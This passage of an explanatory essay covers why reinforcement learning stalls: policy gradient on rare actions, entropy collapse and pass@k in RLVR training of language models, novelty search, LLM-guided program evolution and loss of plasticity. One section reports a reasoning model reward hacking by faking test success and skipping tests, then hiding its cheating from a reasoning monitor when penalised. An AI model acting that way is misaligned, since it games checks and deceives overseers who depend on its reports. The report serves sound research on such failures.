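Making the better action ten times rarer adds about 2.3 time units under selection, but multiplies the time under policy gradient by almost ten. Under selection, a rare type grows in proportion to its numbers, because each carrier leaves copies of itself. Under policy gradient, rarity slows learning in two ways. The learner seldom takes the action, so its score has little effect on the average reward and changes slowly. When the score changes, the action's probability hardly changes with it.

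*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out that natural gradient ascent, which measures steps by how much they change the probabilities, yields the replicator equation. In a large network, computing the exact natural gradient would require a matrix with a row and column for every parameter, so programmers have to approximate the gradient.

Policy gradient is also slow near the optimum. Going from 50% to 99% takes another 54 time units. According to *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), the remaining shortfall in reward shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of steps, for any constant step size.

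A third action can make the best one rarer. Suppose the actions give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the learner chooses them 0.1%, 60% and 39.9% of the time. Selection would increase the best action's share at a rate of 46% per time unit. Policy gradient reduces it at about 4%, because the score of the more common 0.9 action rises much faster. Once that action dominates, the best action's reward is only 0.1 above the average, and its share takes about 5,000 time units to rise from 0.1% to 50%. This is a stall rather than a local optimum, because the best action still becomes dominant eventually.

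The same weakness appears when the best action changes. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) compares softmax policy gradient with Hedge, a method that multiplies each action's weight by a factor that depends on its reward. In the test game, two players each show heads or tails, and the learner wins if they match. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. In longer games, Hedge's shortfall against the best fixed choice stayed nearly constant, while policy gradient's grew. The gap between the two methods widened when the learner had a third action that always lost.

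### How training ends its own exploration

Many developers now train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If all the answers fail or all succeed, their rewards are equal and the problem contributes nothing to the gradient.

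Exploration depends on variety among these answers. A strategy that the model uses 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of appearing in a group of eight answers. At 0.01%, that chance is below 0.1%. Researchers track variety with entropy, which for each choice of token is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% favourite and a 1% alternative have only 0.06.

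In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Ganqu Cui and colleagues applied three reinforcement learning methods to eleven models from four families. Within the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their total improvement. Cui and colleagues fitted a simple relation between the average entropy H and the test score R:

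R = −a × e^H + b

Here a and b are constants for each model and dataset. The score can't rise further once entropy reaches zero, so the formula predicts a maximum score of b − a. A fit to the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 steps to within about 1%.

Entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that were already likely and rises when it reinforces unlikely ones. Likely tokens earn most of the rewards, so entropy usually falls. Cui and colleagues therefore limited the updates for the small share of tokens that reduce entropy most. One version, KL-Cov, kept entropy more than ten times as high as the level where ordinary GRPO plateaued. The verl *Recipe* (2025) reports that KL-Cov raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model. The other version, Clip-Cov, also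 improved the averages but scored slightly lower than GRPO on one of the tests at both sizes. Simply adding a bonus for entropy did not work.

It is less clear that low entropy stops the improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers improved performance by deliberately reducing entropy. A model needs to lose some entropy to answer reliably, so falling entropy can reflect successful learning as well as lost exploration. The fitted curve describes training without special measures to preserve entropy, and KL-Cov's higher scores suggest that the curve's ceiling is not a limit of the model itself.

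### New solutions or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or only makes existing solutions more likely. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises that rate to 90% on one problem but lowers it to zero on the other. The average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while the average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

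Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in practice. They tested models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, including Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate run on competition mathematics, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

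Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k in mathematics, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. For 24 of the 25 problems in one set, the original model had produced valid reasoning at least once. The researchers also raised the randomness of a trained model's output until its entropy matched the original's. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the original over many attempts, so low entropy could not fully explain the loss.

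Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, traced the loss to the first step of a solution. Their model had almost stopped starting some solutions that it could still carry out. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, because a computer can list every solution. Between training steps 50 and 275 of one run, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of all solutions it found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. When the researchers supplied a first number and operation that the model rarely chose, it completed a solution of that kind 21% of the time, compared with 2% without the hint.

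Such comparisons depend on the starting point. Before any reinforcement learning, this model found only 9.7% of the solutions, mainly because fewer than 3% of its answers had the right format. Training first increased the share of solutions it found and then reduced it, but the final model still found slightly more than the original.

Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained for longer and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They reported that their models beat the original across a wide range of pass@k tests, including on tasks where the original failed however many attempts it had. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared a later 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model with its starting model question by question, mostly with thousands of attempts per question. The ProRL model solved 48 questions that the original did not, but failed on 175 that the original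 solved. If the differences were due only to chance, gains and losses should be about equal, so the imbalance probably reflects a real loss.

Training for even longer did not solve the problem. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* says that after thousands of steps, ProRL's gains shrank and its performance stopped improving or began to decline. The company's next method, BroRL, samples many more answers to each problem. NVIDIA reports that the share of problems that passed its filter for useful training examples rose from 41% to 62%.

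*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) offers a stricter test, with 181 school-level competition problems that at least one of its models of up to 8 billion parameters had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Several models trained with RLVR solved few of the problems that their original models had missed.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can reach new solutions by improving familiar steps. If a solution needs 50 steps and a model gets each right 80% of the time, it has about a 1.5% chance of succeeding even once in 1,024 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13 attempts, without having learned any new kind of step.

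### Giving training a success to build on

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model became able to solve some problems early in training that it had previously failed in 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve a larger number later in the same run. From the fifth pass through the training problems to the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

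Most of the training went into problems that the model could already solve. If one answer in eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, and pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can make correct answers more frequent, but it can hardly raise pass@256. Training only on problems with no correct answer among eight raised pass@256 above that of the original model on the difficult tests. Because there were no correct answers to reinforce, this training lowered the probability of the wrong answers the model had sampled, which left more probability for answers it had not tried.

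Bayesian Boundary Gating, a proposed method, gives nearly all the weight to problems with few or no successes and reduces the reward for correct answers.

| Training | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Boundary gating | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

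Boundary gating preserves the range of solvable problems but loses some accuracy on a single attempt. It also has to generate answers to many problems that it then leaves out of the update. The large gain on AIME 2025 is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems, so 10 percentage points is a difference of three problems. Stopping after five passes recovered much of the lost range with less computation.

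Zhou and Li tried to recover lost solutions after training by mixing some of the late model's parameters with those from step 50. This raised the share of solutions it found by 37%, from 11.1% to about 15%, without reducing accuracy. That was still less than half the share the model had found at step 50.

If a model never succeeds, partial credit can provide a starting signal. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles in which a model had to write programs in an unfamiliar language to sort robots by the coloured symbols they carry. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every puzzle in 128 attempts, and ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Giving credit for each test a program passed helped at first, but after about 100 steps the reward levelled off and the model still wrote almost no fully correct programs.

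The researchers then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 more steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%. This is strong evidence that RLVR can teach a model to solve problems far beyond its original reach. If the researchers had stopped during those 450 steps, the puzzles would have looked unlearnable. The researchers also tested transfer on a different task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. Trained models did well on harder versions and new combinations of skills, but poorly on cases that needed a different kind of solution.

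Partial credit was easy to give for the robot-sorting puzzles because the tests already existed. In mathematics, one way to score an unfinished solution is to let the model complete it many times and count the successes. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested rewards of this type in 1,668 runs on six models. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method was ahead of GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 percentage points behind when both had generated the same amount of text and 7.8 points behind after equal training time. The extra feedback is therefore most useful when ordinary rewards give no signal.

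A stronger model can also supply successes that a weaker model doesn't reach on its own. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies problems near a model's limit, shows the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then continues with reinforcement learning. This improved pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Yue and colleagues had found that training on a stronger model's solutions extended what a smaller model could solve. A developer whose model is already the strongest can't use either method.

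### Shortcuts that score as well as the task

A model can also stop learning a task because it has found an easier way to score well, which AI researchers call reward hacking. In a 2025 paper, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described how this happened while one of the company's reasoning models was being trained to write code that passed a set of tests. The model learned to end the program with a success signal before all the tests had run, and to make the testing software skip tests. These tricks worked on every problem in some of the training datasets, and the model came to use them widely.

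This kind of shortcut stalls learning in two ways. First, if honest attempts pass 40% of the time and the shortcut always passes, training makes the shortcut more common, so the model gets less practice writing honest solutions. Second, once all the answers in a group use the shortcut, they receive the same reward, which gives GRPO no learning signal.

Whether the shortcut is a local optimum depends on how a correct solution scores. Suppose a program with memorised answers passes six tests out of ten, an unfinished general solution passes two, and a correct one passes all ten. The memorised answers are a local optimum because moving towards the general solution lowers the score before raising it. More exploration or partial credit for sound intermediate steps could help the search reach the correct solution.

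OpenAI's case was different because the shortcut earned full marks. No honest solution could score higher, and honest attempts scored lower on average when some of them failed. The shortcut was therefore a global optimum of a faulty score, and a better search method would only have found it sooner. A model that already solved every problem honestly would score the same as one that used the shortcut.

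Baker's team discovered the shortcuts by using another language model to monitor the reasoning that the model wrote before acting. OpenAI then corrected the tests and restarted the training run. In a separate experiment, the researchers subtracted reward whenever the monitor detected a plan to cheat. When this penalty was strong enough, the model often continued to cheat but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, which made the remaining cheating harder to find.

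### Rewarding difference instead of progress

A score can mislead a search even when the right answer scores highest. Suppose a robot in a maze scores higher the closer it ends to the exit. If a dead end lies just across a wall from the exit, robots that enter it score well, while those that take the long way round score badly at first. Researchers call such an objective deceptive.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed ignoring the objective. Their method, novelty search, rewards a robot in a maze for ending far from where other robots ended, including earlier ones whose positions the method archived. Once robots have reached a dead end, ending there again earns little reward, so the search spreads to other parts of the maze.

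In 2011 Lehman and Stanley compared ways of evolving neural networks to steer simulated robots through a deceptive maze. With up to 250,000 trials per run, evolution that rewarded closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 runs out of 40. Novelty search succeeded in 39, after about 35,000 trials on average. Evolution that picked parents at random succeeded in 4, so the distance score was no better than having no score.

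Novelty search works well in this maze partly because the walls limit how many different places robots can reach. In a version with an opening in the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places outside, and novelty search rarely reached the exit. Programmers also have to choose how to measure difference. Final position is a natural measure in a maze, but in a search over programs, a poor measure can reward endless useless variation.

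Quality-diversity methods reward both difference and performance. The best known, MAP-Elites, divides possible solutions into cells according to chosen features and keeps the best solution found in each cell. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves programs that rank search results, uses code length and difference from the rest of the population as its features. A short program can therefore survive even if a long one performs better, and it may later lead to a program better than both.

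An archive with ten divisions for each of two features can hold 100 programs. Adding a third feature with ten divisions raises this to 1,000, but many of these programs may be poor starting points that use up computation. The archive preserves variety only in the features its designer chose. If two promising ideas produce programs of similar length and similar difference from the population, they compete for one cell and only one survives.

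### When a language model writes the mutations

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, applies evolutionary search to computer programs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes its cycle. A language model proposes changes to programs in a population, a scoring function tests the changed programs, and the best ones become material for later changes. The language model's parameters stay fixed.

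Language models make far better changes than random mutation, which would usually break a program. They can also revise several parts of a program together, so a single proposal may cross a valley that would stop a search limited to small edits. But a model that sees similar programs in each prompt tends to suggest similar improvements, and the population can fill with versions of one design. *TurboEvolve* (2026) adds that asking for only one new program per call keeps the search narrow and wastes the call if that program is invalid or redundant. It therefore asks the model for several candidates at once and varies the number during the search. The model then processes the prompt once for several programs, but each one still has to be written and tested.

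Many systems divide the population into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. *EvoMaestro* (2026) traces the idea to the isolation of habitats in nature, and it resembles the subdivision in Wright's shifting balance theory. Suppose a search settles early on one design, and there is a 20% chance that this design can lead to the best program. With ten independent islands, the chance that at least one settles on such a design is 89%. But each island gets only a tenth of the computation, so if finishing the best design takes more than that, all ten may fail to reach the best program. Frequent exchange helps a good design spread but also makes the islands more alike.

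FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, regularly erased the half of its islands with the lowest best scores and restarted each from a good program on a surviving island. This saves computation on weak islands, but it can discard an unusual design just before it improves. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) spreads programs between islands more cautiously. Each island has its own language-model agent, which receives the best programs from neighbouring islands and decides whether to use them. The agents can still converge if they all choose the same program.

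The evidence for these measures is uneven. DeepMind compared AlphaEvolve with a version that gave the language model the same starting program every time. The full system did better on both problems tested, matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central sphere. This shows that building on earlier results helps, but not that islands do, because the comparison removed the whole evolving population. RankEvolve states that always modifying the current best program would quickly stall the search. An ablation of ShinkaEvolve, a system Sakana AI released in 2025, supports this. On a circle-packing problem, choosing parents by both score and number of previous offspring worked better than always choosing the best program.

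But a search that always builds on its best program can also succeed. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for packing circles, found for $28 by a single script with no islands or database of programs. A language model repeatedly modified the best solver so far. The first solver already ran from many different starting arrangements, so the script did not need a diverse population of programs to explore different packings. Islands may therefore add little when the program itself can search widely. To measure their contribution, researchers would need to compare versions with and without islands, using the same number of model calls and enough runs to separate the effect from luck.

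### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Preserving variety in a model's outputs may not be enough if the network becomes harder to train. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs. The tasks were about equally difficult, and the researchers tested the network on each one right after training on it. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network's. Researchers call this decline loss of plasticity. Unlike forgetting, it affects performance on new tasks, not just old ones.

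The trained networks had larger weights, less varied internal activity and more inactive neurons, which get little or no gradient to revive them. Dohare's team developed continual backpropagation, which regularly gives new random weights to a very small share of the least useful neurons. Networks trained this way kept learning new tasks well throughout the experiments. The method needs a running estimate of each neuron's usefulness, and the programmer has to choose a replacement rate high enough to keep the problem from returning but not so high that it can destroy useful knowledge. Simpler measures, such as keeping the weights small and adding random noise to them, also reduced the loss of learning ability.

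Language models can lose plasticity too. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters on a series of languages and tested how well they could then learn Vietnamese. Models of every size eventually learned it less well. Larger models kept their plasticity for longer, but doubling the number of parameters less than doubled the time before the loss appeared. The loss also occurred when the mixture of languages stayed the same throughout training, so abrupt changes of task are not its only cause.

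The largest of these models is much smaller than deployed language models, and the trend may not continue unchanged. If it does continue, a developer who keeps updating one model will eventually find that new data improves it less than before. Starting again from random parameters would restore plasticity, but the developer would have to repeat all the earlier training.
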